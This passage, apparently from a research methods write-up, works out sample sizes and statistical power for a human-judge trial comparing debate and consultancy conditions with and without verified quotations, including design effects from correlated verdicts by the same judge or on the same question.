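The trial needs enough verdicts to have a good chance of detecting a real difference. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true difference is as large as they assume. At the 5% significance level, the number of independent verdicts needed in each condition is about

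$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accuracies in the two conditions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

For accuracies of 78% and 88%, the formula gives

$$\frac{7.84\times(0.1716+0.1056)}{0.10^2}\approx 220.$$

Detecting a difference between 83% and 88% would take about 775 verdicts per condition. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed because the calculation divides by the square of the difference. The six conditions would need about 1,300 verdicts in total to detect a 10-point difference and 4,650 to detect a 5-point difference.

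Testing whether quotations help more in debate than in consultancy takes more verdicts than testing whether they help in just one of them, because the result includes random error from four accuracy figures instead of two. Suppose verified quotations raise accuracy from 78% to 88% in debate but leave it at 70% in consultancy. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 550 verdicts in each of the four conditions.

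These figures assume that every verdict is independent, which is true only if each judge and each question appears once per condition. A careless judge may make several mistakes, and a badly argued debate may mislead everyone who reads it. If each judge gives $m$ verdicts and each question receives $k$ verdicts in a condition, the required number grows by a factor of about

$$1+(m-1)\rho_J+(k-1)\rho_Q.$$

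Here $\rho_J$ is the correlation between verdicts by the same judge, and $\rho_Q$ is the correlation between verdicts on the same question. Using the same questions across conditions reduces $\rho_Q$, because a question that is equally hard in every condition doesn't affect the comparison. The remaining correlation comes from quotations helping more on some questions than on others.

The table shows how many verdicts each condition would need under two plans if both correlations are 0.05. Researchers would need to check that figure in a pilot study.

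| Verdicts per judge | Verdicts per question | Increase | 78% against 88% | 83% against 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.15 times | About 250 | About 890 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.4 times | About 530 | About 1,860 |

The second plan needs more verdicts but far fewer people. Detecting the larger difference would take about 53 judges per condition instead of 250, and about 3,200 verdicts across all six conditions. That is realistic, since Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 verdicts in their whole project. Detecting the smaller difference in all six conditions would take about 11,200 verdicts.

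The consultancy conditions might need a larger increase. Khan and colleagues found that judges differed from one another much more in consultancies than in debates, mainly when the consultant defended the wrong answer. Larger differences between judges mean a higher $\rho_J$.

Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants across ten groups, assuming what statisticians call a medium effect. In a simple comparison of two groups with accuracy near 50%, that is a difference of about 25 percentage points. Researchers who planned a citation trial on the same assumption could easily miss a ten-point gain.

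Recruiting more judges can't make up for having too few questions. If $\rho_Q$ is 0.05, even an unlimited number of verdicts on 38 questions would give no more precision than 760 independent ones. Telling 83% from 88% takes 775, so the trial would need at least 39 questions and, in practice, many more.
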